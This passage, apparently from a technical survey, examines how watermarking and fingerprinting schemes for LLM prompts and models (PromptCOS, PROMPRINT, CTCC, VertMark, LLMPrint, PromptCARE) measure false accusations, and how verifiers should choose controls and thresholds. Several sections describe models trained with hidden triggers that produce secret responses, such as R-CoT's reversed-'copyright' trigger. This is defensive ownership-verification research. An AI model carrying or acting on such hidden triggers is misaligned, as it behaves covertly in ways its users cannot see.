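A key becomes unreliable when it favours phrases that many people use. If the key makes common nouns green after "the", almost every English text gets a higher score. Another key will do the opposite, and the two effects cancel out in the average. But a provider uses one key for all texts, so its false positive rate can be higher than the average. Dao and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the scheme with four preceding tokens instead of one. The share of keys above 1.5% fell from 11.8% to zero on general web text, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on program code. Code contains licence headers and templates that are identical in many files, so even four-token contexts recur.

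A signal mark is like a fixed key in this respect, because the verifier compares the same string with every suspect's replies. The binomial model describes a typical mark of a given length, but some marks are much worse, and they may be bad only for certain applications. For example, "educaçãoscrap" could be safe for English-language applications but often produce false positives for Portuguese ones.

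### How the choice of mark changes the risk

PromptCOS allows the mark to contain only tokens that are in the marked prompt but not in the query. From these, the optimiser selects the tokens that make the marked prompt most likely to produce the target. It does not favour rare tokens, so whether the mark is distinctive depends on what else is available to the optimiser.

An ablation, in which Yang and colleagues removed or strengthened parts of the method, shows how much this matters. They used a Llama-family model on mathematics problems:

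| Version of PromptCOS | Marked prompts | Unmarked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (mark repeated twice in the target) | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| More auxiliary tokens | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mark repeated three times | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| No auxiliary tokens | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| No auxiliary tokens, mark not repeated | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Without auxiliary tokens, the average watermark similarity on unmarked prompts rose from 0.21 to 0.93. An owner who tested only marked prompts would have missed this rise, because the average on those prompts stayed at 1.00. The smallest gap between a marked and an unmarked score was 0.03, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them.

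An average of 0.93 is too high to come from chance matches between letters. For a 14-character mark, it corresponds to 13 matches, which is practically impossible under the binomial model. The unmarked systems must have been writing the mark, or something very close to it, in response to the query. Yang and colleagues explain that the mark is harder to generate without auxiliary tokens, so the optimiser tends towards marks that are "simple rather than unique". With little of the prompt left to adjust, the optimiser probably relies on the query instead. If the query alone can make the model write a simple string, the model will write it under any system prompt, and the loss will be low.

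Requiring three repetitions of the mark raised the unmarked average to 0.48, close to the 0.5 that Yang and colleagues treat as a failure. This may be because a longer target is harder to produce, and the easiest way to produce it is to pick tokens that the model tends to repeat anyway. Adding auxiliary tokens lowered the unmarked average to 0.06. The extra freedom in the prompt seems to let the optimiser tie the mark to the prompt itself. These results come from one model and one task, so the size of the effects may differ elsewhere, but changing these settings will probably change the false positive rate too.

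The average of 0.00 in the last row is hard to reconcile with the published scoring rule. Under that rule, a single shared character is normally enough for a score above zero, so this average would mean that almost no reply shared a character with the mark. This is possible if the mark was in a script that the replies never used, such as Cyrillic. Otherwise, the figure is more evidence that the evaluation used a different rule. A mark in an unfamiliar script has a very low q only in applications whose users don't write in that script.

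Yang and colleagues rejected brand names as marks because the marked prompts often failed to produce them, which is a false-negative problem. They list the weak link between the mark and its owner as a limitation, and suggest that future work encode ownership information in the mark.

Brand names also carry a risk of false positives. Many are short, and most long replies score 0.60 against a 5-character name by chance. A well-known name may also appear in full for ordinary reasons, such as when a shopping assistant lists products or a support chatbot compares its company with a competitor. A string such as "WORLDalipicker" avoids both problems but does not identify its owner, so the owner needs separate proof of having chosen it before the test.

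Owners can screen a mark before using it. Dividing the length of the longest ordinary word in the mark by the length of the whole mark gives the score that word can produce by itself. In "educaçãoscrap", the word "educação" can produce a score of 0.62. The owner can also slide the mark over a large collection of text similar to what suspect applications write, in all the languages they serve, and run the optimiser again if the scores are too high. These checks will find marks that resemble common words or phrases, but they might have missed the marks that scored 0.93 in the ablation, because a string can be rare in ordinary text and still be easy to elicit with the right query. To find marks like that, the owner has to send the query to systems that do not contain the marked prompt.

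## Running the controls: unmarked prompts, unmarked models and ordinary queries

In a control run, the verifier tries the procedure on systems known to lack the mark. These runs are easy to get wrong because different experiments have similar names, and only some of them measure wrongful accusations. A low false positive rate among the controls also may not apply to the suspect systems if the two groups have little in common.

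### Two meanings of "normal"

In PromptCOS, a "normal prompt" is a system prompt with no mark. Yang and colleagues send the verification query to a model with such a prompt and score the reply. In work on model fingerprints, "normal" more often describes the user's message. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers choose unusual queries so that a marked model will not give the secret response to "normal user prompts". The corresponding experiment is to send everyday messages to a marked model and count how often the secret response appears.

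Sending the verification query to unmarked systems measures how often they match by chance, while sending everyday messages to marked systems measures only how often the mark appears when it shouldn't. Papers may report either result as a "false positive rate". In one appendix of PromptCOS, Yang and colleagues use "normal" in two senses. They label the replies to everyday queries "Normal" and describe the marked prompt in those runs as "used as a normal prompt". Only the replies labelled "Verification*" bear on false positives.

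A false positive rate of zero may therefore cover only one kind of error. In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add unnecessary checking steps to their reasoning when a question contains the trigger "thgirypoc" ("copyright" backwards). They report a false positive rate of 0% for both models on two sets of mathematics problems. This rate is the share of questions without the trigger that set off the extra steps in the marked model, so it measures only stray marks. During verification, the owner adds the trigger and also switches to a special system prompt intended to bring out the extra steps. An unmarked model might follow that system prompt and check its work too. Zhang and colleagues did not test an unmarked model with the special prompt and the trigger, so the rate of chance matches is unknown.

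### The full set of runs

A complete design varies the system, the query and the base model (the language model the application runs on). For a marked system prompt, the "same" base model is the one for which the owner optimised the prompt.

| System | Query | Base model | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Verification | Same | How often the verifier finds a mark that is there |
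| Marked | Verification | Different | Whether the mark still works after a thief moves the prompt to another model |
| Unmarked | Verification | Same | Chance matches in applications built on the owner's model |
| Unmarked | Verification | Different | Chance matches in applications built on other models |
| Marked | Ordinary | Same | Stray marks that the owner's users may see |
| Marked | Ordinary | Different | Stray marks after a move to another model |
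| Unmarked | Ordinary | Same | How often text like the mark turns up anyway |
| Unmarked | Ordinary | Different | The same background rate for other models |

Only runs that send the verification query to an unmarked system can give a false positive rate. Sending ordinary queries to the same system helps explain that rate. If scores are high for both kinds of query, the mark resembles ordinary text and the owner needs a different one. If scores are high only for the verification query, the query is eliciting the mark, and changing the query may be enough.

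Yang and colleagues did not test other base models. They see little need to, because an optimised prompt often loses more than 30% of its performance when moved to another model. That loss may deter thieves from switching models, but innocent developers may use any model. The verifier usually cannot see which model a suspect application runs on. If a different model happens to answer the query with something close to the mark, the verifier cannot tell from the score that the application could not have benefited from the stolen prompt.

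A model fingerprint marks the model itself, so the closest control is the same model before the owner marked it. Other models derived from the same base are slightly less similar, and unrelated models are less similar still. An innocent developer is likely to have one of these less similar models, so testing only the owner's original model is incomplete.

Which queries count as ordinary also depends on the scheme. Gloaguen and colleagues trained models to put a statistical watermark in their answers to prompts from one domain, which was French in their main experiments. A French speaker who uses the marked model is sending verification queries without knowing it, and the replies should contain the watermark. To look for stray marks, the owner has to use queries in other languages.

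### What the PromptCOS controls show

Yang and colleagues began with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a tool that uses a language model to write candidate system prompts for a task and a benchmark to select and improve them. For each task, they generated several candidates, marked a random subset and kept the rest as controls. Choosing at random strengthens the design, because if they had marked only the best prompts, a difference in score might have come from the quality of the prompts instead of the mark.

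The tests used one benchmark each for question answering, mathematics and programming. Three general-purpose models were tested on the first two tasks and two specialised models on programming, giving eight combinations of model and task. Across these, the watermark similarity averaged 0.99 for marked prompts and 0.17 for controls.

An average does not show whether any single control came close to a threshold. But Yang and colleagues also report the smallest distance between a marked score and a control score in each combination. Since no marked score can exceed 1, no control can have scored more than 1 minus that distance. The last column below applies this calculation:

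| Model and task | Marked prompts, average | Controls, average | Highest control, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, question answering | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| TinyLlama, mathematics | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, question answering | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, mathematics | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2, question answering | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2, mathematics | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
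| CodeGemma 2B, programming | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| CodeGemma 7B, programming | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

On these figures, a threshold of 0.5 would have produced no false positives in any combination. The averages alone could not establish this, but the result depends on the scoring rule behind the figures, which is unclear.

The controls also revealed a failure in a competing method. For TinyLlama on question answering, marked prompts averaged 0.67 under the text-only adaptation of PromptCARE, which might have looked usable without the controls. But the controls averaged 0.54, and the smallest distance between the two groups was 0.06.

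Yang and colleagues found no false positives, but they don't say how many controls they ran, so it is hard to judge how much this result means. They also don't give the number of replies per prompt or the decoding settings, which determine how randomly the model picks each token. Some of the figures suggest that the number of controls may have been small, at least in the ablation. For the standard version of TinyLlama on mathematics, the average scores of the two groups are 1.00 and 0.21, and the smallest distance between a marked prompt's score and a control's is 0.79, exactly the difference between the averages. This can happen only if all the marked prompts had practically the same score and so did all the controls, or if there was just one of each. The main experiment has the same two averages but a smallest distance of 0.72, so it probably used a different or larger set.

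The controls also come from a narrow population. They have the same generator, task and base model as the marked prompts, so they are good stand-ins for the prompts of a competitor who used APE on the same benchmark, but poor ones for most commercial system prompts, which may run to several pages and set a persona, a reply format and rules for unclear messages. The models are small too, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. A larger model might respond differently to a meaningless query, for example by quoting it and asking what the user meant.

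### Ten million comparisons in PROMPRINT

PROMPRINT has a much larger and more varied set of controls. Lee and colleagues collected 10,000 English system prompts from three public sources and randomly divided them into ten groups of 1,000. For each prompt, they made a query and a target first token. They tried each query with its own prompt and with the other 999 in the group, which gives almost ten million control comparisons for each of four models.

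| Model | Probability of the target under its own prompt | Average under the other prompts | Highest under any other prompt, averaged over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.6% | 0.8% | 8.6% |

The last column is the most useful for judging the risk to a particular developer. With the Llama model, a typical query produces the target in about one reply in 48 across all the other prompts, but in about one reply in six under the prompt where it does so most often. Some queries produce it in more than one reply in five under some other prompt. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues drew 100 prompts per model from those with such queries and showed that using several queries together reduces the problem.

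The false positive rate depends heavily on the decoding method. The target was never the most likely first token under any other prompt, so if every application always chose the most likely token, the verifier would have recorded no false positives in ten million comparisons. Many applications sample at random instead, and the percentages in the table then apply unless the operator has changed the sampling settings. Lee and colleagues used the model's original probabilities and did not test other settings.

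Random prompts are also fairly easy controls. One published example is a system prompt for a primary school mathematics teacher, with the target token "If". Many explanations of a mathematics problem could start with "If", but most of the other 999 prompts in a random group will be unrelated to mathematics. Prompts for other mathematics tutors would be a more demanding test.

In their robustness tests, Lee and colleagues could delete an average of between 15% and 44% of the words in a protected prompt before the target stopped being the most likely first token, depending on the model and on where the deletions fell. They present this as protection against a thief who edits the prompt, but it also means that a near-duplicate with most of the same wording still matches. Two developers who adapt the same public template could have that much text in common without either having copied the other.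 An owner who started from a template should therefore include other prompts built on it among the controls.

### Near-triggers and unmarked models in CTCC

In *CTCC* (2025), the marked model gives a fixed secret response when two messages contradict each other. For example, a user says that they dislike drinking water and later reports having drunk three bottles of it. The training data included 500 dialogues with a contradiction, 500 that began in the same way but continued consistently, and 1,000 unrelated conversations. The consistent continuations, called the suppression set, are hard negatives, meaning that they resemble the trigger but should not produce the secret response.

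To test for chance matches, the evaluation gave three unmarked models about 100 contradictory dialogues each, and none produced the secret response. The marked versions of the same models received 100 consistent continuations and 100 unrelated conversations, and they never produced it either. Half of those 200 dialogues came from the training data, so only the other 100 tested how the models handle new material.

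Two further tests found a stray-mark rate of 0%, one on 200 hand-inspected multi-turn prompts and the other on 5,000 samples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. *CTCC* reports 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting, an earlier method that uses rare tokens as triggers, and up to 10% for HashChain, which uses natural questions. These are rates of stray marks, so they do not mean that a verifier using HashChain would accuse up to 10% of innocent developers.

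The Dolly result is also weaker evidence than 5,000 samples would suggest. Dolly consists mainly of single instructions, while this trigger needs two messages that contradict each other, so few of the samples can have resembled it. The 100 consistent continuations are a smaller but more demanding test.

Gloaguen and colleagues also used unmarked models as controls. They ran five independent verifications on each of three models before adding the fingerprint, and five more after. All 15 runs on the unmarked models were negative, and all 15 on the marked models were positive. Each run combined many replies, so it tested the model fairly thoroughly. But there were only three control models, and 15 negative runs are compatible with a false positive rate of several percent.

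### When an unchanged answer counts as the mark

Most schemes look for an unusual output, but in *VertMark*, Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) look for an unchanged one. They edit a medical, financial or legal model so that it treats a rare trigger word almost like a common word from the field. The verifier sends the model a text with the common word and the same text with the trigger in its place, and counts matching answers as evidence of the mark.

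An innocent model may also give the same answer twice, simply because the word makes no difference to it. Without a correction, a model that ignores the substitution passes by default. Cheng and colleagues address this for classification tasks by adding a third version of each text, with a control word that has no link to the mark. For the trigger "Lodging", the control word is "Residence". Let a be the number of texts for which the prediction changes when the trigger replaces the common word, and b the number for which the trigger and control versions get different predictions. The score is

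(b − a)/b

and is set to 0 if b = 0. A classifier that ignores every substitution therefore no longer passes.

A classifier that ignores almost every substitution can still get a perfect score. If the trigger changes no predictions and the control word changes one, then a = 0 and b = 1, and the score is 100% based on a single text. The verifier should report b along with the score and treat the result as inconclusive when b is small.

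There is no such correction for generated text. Two replies count as a match if a separate model rates their meanings as similar enough, so an application that gives stock answers could pass regularly. On the original, unmarked models, 0% to 18% of text pairs looked marked in classification tasks and 3% to 22% in generation tasks. The highest rate was for an analysis of cancer research papers, where the model probably has few possible answers. On marked models, 85% to 93% of pairs matched in the generation tasks. These are rates per text pair, and the false positive rate per suspect depends on how many matching pairs the verifier requires.

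Cheng and colleagues also tested models that contained another owner's mark. They made three versions of a legal model, one for each of three fictional owners, and checked each version with all three owners' trigger words. They then did the same with a second legal model. The matching trigger words scored between 85% and 92%, and the other owners' trigger words scored between 1% and 24%.

PromptCOS owners can borrow this idea by sending each marked prompt the queries that belong to their other marked prompts. These controls include the strange tokens of a marked prompt, which ordinary controls lack and which may by themselves make a model more likely to produce strange output. Ten marked prompts give 90 additional control combinations without any new prompts, although the combinations are not independent, because each prompt and each query appears nine times.

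### Choosing controls that could fail

Verifiers seldom choose suspects at random. They look at competitors and at applications that behave like their own, and these are also the innocent systems most likely to produce a similar reply. The controls should therefore include systems that have some reason to match:

- **The original prompt before marking.** It has nearly all the same wording as the marked prompt. If it produces the mark, the mark does not depend on the tokens that the owner added.
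- **Other prompts for the same task.** These should include prompts by other people, prompts from other optimisers and anything based on the same public template.
- **Prompts that contain words from the mark.** For "educaçãoscrap", a suitable control is a prompt for a Portuguese-language school application that mentions "educação" several times.
- **Prompts that make the application quote its users.** Lee and colleagues added the instruction to "briefly repeat the user's query" to protected prompts, to see whether it would suppress the target token. Adding it to unmarked prompts would show how much of the score comes from the query itself.
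- **An empty system prompt.** This shows what the query elicits without any help from a prompt.
- **Other base models.** The list should start with close relatives of the owner's model and include the models that commercial applications in the field commonly use.

The verifier still needs a random sample of ordinary applications, because hard controls show how a scheme can fail but exaggerate how often it fails across the population. The verifier should report the two groups separately. If 3 of 20 hard controls and none of 200 random ones reach the threshold, combining them into 3 out of 220 would hide both results. When the suspect resembles the hard controls, their rate is more relevant.

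### Matching the conditions

Each control should go through the same procedure as a suspect. If the verifier sends the query to a suspect five times and keeps the highest score, it must do the same for every control. The limit on reply length, the handling of capitals and spaces, and the rule for refusals and empty replies must also be the same.

Decoding settings need particular care because they affect how often texts match. In VertMark, the medical text model normally chooses the most likely token each time, and 85% of text pairs matched. When Cheng and colleagues switched it to random sampling, only 60% to 65% matched, because sampling makes any two replies differ more. Unmarked models should match less often under sampling for the same reason, so a verifier who measured the controls with sampling and then tested a suspect without it would underestimate the false positive rate.

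The operator of a suspect application rarely discloses these settings. Identical replies to a repeated query suggest that the application uses little or no randomness, or that it reuses stored answers. If the settings remain unclear, the verifier can run the controls at several plausible ones and use the results from the least favourable.

The way an application assembles its input can matter too. The code in Yang and colleagues' paper puts the plain labels "System:", "User:" and "Assistant:" around the text. Many chat models were trained with their own special markers, and commercial applications normally use those, so controls for commercial suspects should use them as well.

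### Repeating runs and separating the data

When an application samples at random, a single reply is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, so the verifier needs several replies from each control. But more replies from one application cannot replace more applications. Suppose a verifier collects 20 replies from each of 50 control applications, and 20 of the 1,000 replies reach the threshold, a rate of 2% per reply. If all 20 came from one application, that innocent application matched every time and the other 49 never did. If they came from 20 different applications, a verifier who accuses after any match in 20 replies would accuse 40% of the innocent developers. The results should therefore list the number of matches for each application as well as the total.

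The verifier also has to use separate controls for design and measurement. Design includes tuning the query, rejecting marks that perform badly and choosing the threshold. These steps adapt the procedure to the controls used, so it will tend to do better on them than on new ones. PROMPRINT reports a preliminary test in which the average probability of the target under other prompts was 7.6% when the optimiser used no contrasting prompts and 5.2% when it used ten. Lee and colleagues do not state whether those ten could also appear among the 999 test prompts, but they would make up only 1% of the controls, so the effect on the average would be small.

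The overlap may be more serious in VertMark. For generated text, Cheng and colleagues choose the similarity threshold that best separates marked from unmarked results on the verification texts. They appear to measure the false positive rate on the same texts with the same unmarked model, which would make the published rates somewhat too low.

A simple precaution is to divide the controls into a design group and a test group before designing anything, and to leave the test group untouched until the mark, query, scoring rule and threshold are final. The controls should be divided by origin, so that prompts from the same template or developer stay together. Otherwise the test group contains near-copies of controls used in the design. If the owner changes the mark because of a problem found in the test, the test group has become part of the design, and the next measurement needs new controls.

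### Reading the highest-scoring replies

After scoring, someone should read the replies with the highest scores, including those below the threshold, because the score doesn't show why a reply scored high. The reply may quote the query, contain an ordinary word that is also part of the mark, or repeat one word in a loop. These causes need different remedies, and some will affect a whole class of applications. If one Portuguese tutoring application scores 0.62 because of "educação", the verifier should test more applications of that kind before using the mark on any of them.

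Reading the replies can also uncover mistakes in the scoring code. The discrepancy in the "World picker" score is visible only because Yang and colleagues printed the reply. Verifiers should keep every control reply, with the date, model version and settings, so that others can score it again under a different rule.

When the verifier uses live applications with hidden system prompts as controls, one that scores high may be a clone that contains the mark. The verifier needs independent evidence before excluding it, because removing every high scorer on suspicion would guarantee a low measured false positive rate. Prompts that the verifier can read in full are safer controls, as are saved prompts and models that date from before the owner created the mark and therefore cannot contain it.

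## Setting the threshold

Once the controls have scores, the verifier must decide how high a suspect has to score before accusing its developer. A higher threshold protects more innocent developers but misses more real copies. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes how to limit the rate of the more harmful error and then make the other error as rare as that limit allows. For example, missing a cancer is worse than ordering unnecessary tests. In copyright verification, the worse error is usually a false accusation, so the verifier chooses a maximum false positive rate, such as 1%, and looks for the lowest threshold that meets that limit.

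Verifiers can pick a threshold by eye, take it from the highest control scores, calculate it from a model of chance, or rank the suspect among the controls. Picking by eye is easiest but gives no false positive rate.

### The gap in the PromptCOS results

Yang and colleagues give no value for the "empirical threshold" in PromptCOS. The closest they come is marking average scores above 0.5 on unmarked prompts as failures. They measure separation by the minimum gap between a marked prompt's score and a control's. This gap averages 0.74 across the eight combinations of model and task, and is smallest for Gemma 2 on question answering, at 0.60.

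With a gap of 0.60, the highest control in that worst case scored at most 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, but the averages give a tighter limit. Marked prompts averaged 0.95, so the lowest of them scored at most 0.95 and the highest control at most 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The controls averaged 0.29, so the highest of them scored at least 0.29 and the lowest marked prompt at least 0.29 + 0.60 = 0.89. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.89 would have classified every prompt correctly.

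Across all eight combinations, the same calculation gives every control a score of 0.36 or less and every marked prompt a score of 0.81 or more. A threshold of 0.8 would have worked as well as 0.5 in these experiments, and it would be much safer for innocent developers. The everyday word "educação", which scores 0.62 against the mark "educaçãoscrap", would no longer be enough for an accusation. The owner can easily check whether the marked prompt still passes a high threshold by running it many times, but nobody can test every innocent application. This assumes that the published figures were calculated with the verifier's scoring rule.

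A 14-character mark can score exactly 0.5 (7/14), so at a threshold of 0.5 it matters whether the score must reach the threshold or exceed it. Under the model of pure chance, with q = 0.07 and 1,000 windows, 1.8% of unrelated replies score 0.5 or more. If the score has to exceed 0.5, as in PromptCOS, a reply needs at least eight matches and the rate falls to 0.1%.

### Why the gap is not a false positive rate

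The gap depends on just two scores, the lowest marked one and the highest control. Adding a control can raise the highest control score but never lower it, so the gap can only stay the same or shrink. Suppose that every marked prompt scores 1.00 and that innocent replies follow the same model of chance:

| Number of controls | Most likely highest control score | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/14 (0.36) | 0.64 |
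| 10 | 6/14 (0.43) | 0.57 |
| 100 | 7/14 (0.50) | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 8/14 (0.57) | 0.43 |

Every row uses the same scheme, with the same false positive rate at any given threshold. An owner who runs one control can usually report a wider gap than an owner who runs 1,000. Yang and colleagues do not state how many controls they ran, so nobody can convert their 0.74 into a false positive rate.

The gap also doesn't separate false positives from missed copies. In the ablation, two versions of PromptCOS had small gaps for opposite reasons. Without auxiliary tokens, the gap was 0.03 because the controls scored almost as high as the marked prompts, which puts innocent developers at risk of false accusation. With auxiliary tokens but no repetition of the mark, the gap was 0.14 because the marked prompts averaged only 0.42. No control in that version can have scored above 0.42 − 0.14 = 0.28, so a threshold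 of 0.5 would have produced no false positives among the controls but would have missed many copies.

### A cut-off from the highest control scores

A verifier who wants a false positive rate of at most 5% might set the cut-off at the score that only 5% of the controls exceed, known as the 95% quantile. Tong and colleagues tested this common practice by simulating 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 controls, and choosing a cut-off from each. Only about half of the cut-offs had a true false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

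The reason is that the quantile of a sample is about as likely to fall below the true quantile as above it. The verifier has to move the cut-off up to allow for an unlucky sample. Let n be the number of controls and α the maximum false positive rate. If the verifier accuses only suspects that score above the k-th lowest control, the probability that the real rate still exceeds α is at most

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summing over j = k, …, n

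Tong and colleagues choose the smallest k that brings this probability below a tolerance, such as 5%. With 500 controls and a limit of 5%, at most 16 controls can score above the cut-off, instead of the 25 that the simple quantile allows.

With fewer controls, the verifier has to set the cut-off at the highest control score. The formula then reduces to (1 − α)^n, the probability that n innocent cases all miss the top α of the distribution. For α = 5%, this probability drops below 5% at n = 59, and for α = 1%, at n = 299. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that below these minimums no control score is a safe cut-off, because if the highest one fails, the lower ones must fail too. If one score is unusually high, the verifier may want to leave one control above the cut-off, which requires 93 controls for a 5% limit and 473 for a 1% limit.

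Only controls kept out of the design count towards these numbers, and several replies from one application count as one control.

### Ranking the suspect among the controls

The verifier can also skip the fixed cut-off and ask how unusual the suspect's score would be for an innocent system. The answer is a p-value, the probability that an innocent system would score at least as high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that uses only ranks. For high scores it is

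p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

Suppose a verifier has 99 controls for a 14-character mark. One scores 0.50, three score 0.43 and the rest score less. If a suspect scores 0.43, four controls score at least as high, so p = (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. A suspect that scores 0.57 is above every control, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. A perfect copy of the mark, with a score of 1.00, gets the same p-value, because 99 controls cannot give a value below 0.01. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 controls.

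The formula works because an innocent suspect from the same population as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first is therefore 1%, or slightly less if ties are possible. This reasoning holds for any distribution of scores, but it fails if the suspect comes from a different population. For example, if all the controls are English-language applications, the p-value for a Portuguese one is unreliable.

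The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of controls that the verifier might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an "unlucky" set may get too many false positives in every later test. With 99 controls and a rule that accuses any suspect with p = 0.01, the real false positive rate exceeds 1% for about 37% of verifiers and 3% for about 5% of them. This is why the rank-based p-value seems to need fewer controls than the cut-off of Tong and colleagues:

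| Limit on the false positive rate | Controls to meet it on average | Controls to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The middle column may be enough for a single test with fresh controls. A verifier who will use the same controls for many suspects should follow the last column, since one bad draw of controls affects every accusation. Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values that hold for a given set of controls at a chosen confidence level, but using them misses more true positives.

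### A cut-off from a model of chance

A verifier with few controls may be tempted to calculate the threshold instead. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) does this for invisible watermarks in images, audio and video, which carry a message made of bits. It sets the number of bits that must match the expected message so that unmarked content would pass at most once in a million tries, if each of its bits were an independent coin toss. For a 32-bit message, at least 30 bits have to match. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings, 529 have no more than two errors, so the probability of passing by chance is about one in eight million.

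The verifier needs controls to check the assumption behind the calculation, even though the calculation itself doesn't use them. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested the built-in detectors of the TrustMark watermark, which look for any valid message instead of a particular one. These detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, so the researchers recommend testing for the expected message.

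The coin-toss assumption is much less realistic for a signal mark. Under the binomial model, a threshold of 8/14, or 0.57, keeps the false positive rate below 1% for a 14-character mark and 1,000 windows, but the word "educação" alone can push a reply above that threshold. The model is still useful as a lower limit on the false positive rate. If it gives a rate of 2% at some threshold, real applications are unlikely to have a lower rate unless their replies are shorter or share fewer letters with the mark, so the verifier can reject that threshold without running any controls.

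### Thirteen unrelated models in LLMPrint

LLMPrint recognises models instead of prompts, and it has a documented method for setting its threshold from controls. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) craft 300 prompts for which the owner's model slightly prefers one word to another as its first token, such as "cat" to "dog". The score is the share of these preferences that a suspect model shares. If the suspect returns only text, the verifier sends each prompt 100 times and counts which word comes up more often.

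Unrelated models will share some of these preferences by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore score 13 models unrelated to the owner's and set the threshold at the mean of those scores plus 1.64 standard deviations. About 5% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the intended false positive rate is 5%.

With only thirteen models, the smallest possible rank-based p-value is 1/14, or 0.07, so the 5% depends entirely on the assumption that the scores are normal. Even if they are, a sample this small gives imprecise estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and the average false positive rate is about 7%. To be 95% confident of staying below 5%, the verifier would have to add about 2.7 standard deviations instead of 1.64.

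In the tests, the threshold produced fewer false positives than intended. Hu and colleagues protected five base models in turn and tried each fingerprint on modified versions of the other four. Some versions had been trained further and others had been quantised, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The researchers tested both groups with and without access to token probabilities, which gave 20 false positive rates. Sixteen were zero and the highest was 1.5%. The method identified between 81% and 98% of the models derived from the protected one. In two further tests with larger base models, none of the 693 unrelated models matched.

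Each of the 20 rates was measured on 161 to 415 suspects, but all the suspects descend from four base models. Versions of the same model tend to have similar preferences, so the results mainly show that these families do not resemble one another. They are weaker evidence about an innocent model from a family that Hu and colleagues did not test.

Hu and colleagues also ran LLMmap, a competing method that has no threshold and instead compares a suspect with a database of known models and returns the nearest one. It wrongly attributed 56% of the unrelated quantised models to the protected model, Llama 3 8B, although their true base models were also in the database. LLMmap cannot return "no match", so it always misidentifies a model from outside the database.

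### PromptCARE and the burden of proof

*PromptCARE* (Yao, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard significance level instead of a threshold chosen from controls. It sends 512 queries containing a secret trigger to the suspect service and to the owner's service, which uses the marked prompt. It then uses a two-sample t-test to check whether the tokens returned by the two services have different means. It repeats this ten times, averages the p-values, and rejects the hypothesis that the means are equal if the average is below 0.05.

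Their paper says in its description of the verification step that a rejection means the two prompts are independent, but in its description of the metrics that it means they are dependent. The results show that the first reading is right, because stolen prompts mostly have p-values close to 1 and independently developed prompts mostly have very small ones.

PromptCARE therefore treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of copying. The 0.05 threshold limits how often the test misses a copy that behaves exactly like the owner's service. It does not limit false accusations, which are more likely with fewer queries because the test is then less able to tell an innocent service from the owner's.

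Suppose the owner's service returns one of the secret tokens for 90% of queries and an innocent service does so for 70%. The test will almost certainly detect the difference and clear the innocent service if the verifier sends 512 queries to each, but with 20 queries to each it will miss the difference about 60% of the time. Because each miss counts as a finding of copying, a verifier could falsely accuse more services by sending fewer queries.

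Some independent prompts failed the test in the published experiments, meaning that their averages were above 0.05 and they would count as copies. None of the 36 independent continuous prompts, which consist of numbers fed directly into the model, failed, but 5 of the 18 made of ordinary tokens did. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak results for one model, OPT-1.3b, to its low accuracy on the tasks. In another experiment, which hid the trigger among the words of the query, 4 of 9 independent prompts failed, two of them by a wide margin, with averages of 0.60 and 0.65.

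To limit false accusations, the test's null hypothesis has to be that the suspect is innocent, as it is for the rank-based p-value. Another option is an equivalence test, in which the verifier sets a margin in advance and accuses only if the data show that the services differ by less than that margin. With too few queries, the verifier would then make no accusation. But the margin has to be based on controls, because two independent services may also behave alike.

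### Why averaged p-values need a correction

Averaging the ten p-values can also give an invalid p-value, even if each of the ten is valid. A valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis under test is true. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) explains that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value, and that no smaller factor guarantees this in general.

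An example shows why the factor is 2. Let the first p-value be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When it is below 0.1, let the second be 0.1 minus the first; otherwise, let the two be equal. Each p-value is valid by itself, but their average is 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. In a test that assumes innocence, using the average without doubling it could double the rate of false accusations.

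In PromptCARE, a high p-value leads to an accusation, so doubling the average p-value would lead to more accusations against innocent developers. The number of independent prompts that count as copies would rise from 5 to 8 out of 18 in the first experiment with ordinary tokens, and from 4 to 7 out of 9 in the one with hidden triggers. Even without doubling, one run with a high p-value can outweigh the rest. If nine runs give p = 0.001 and the tenth gives 0.60, the average is 0.061 and the innocent prompt counts as a copy.

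### When a threshold stops being valid

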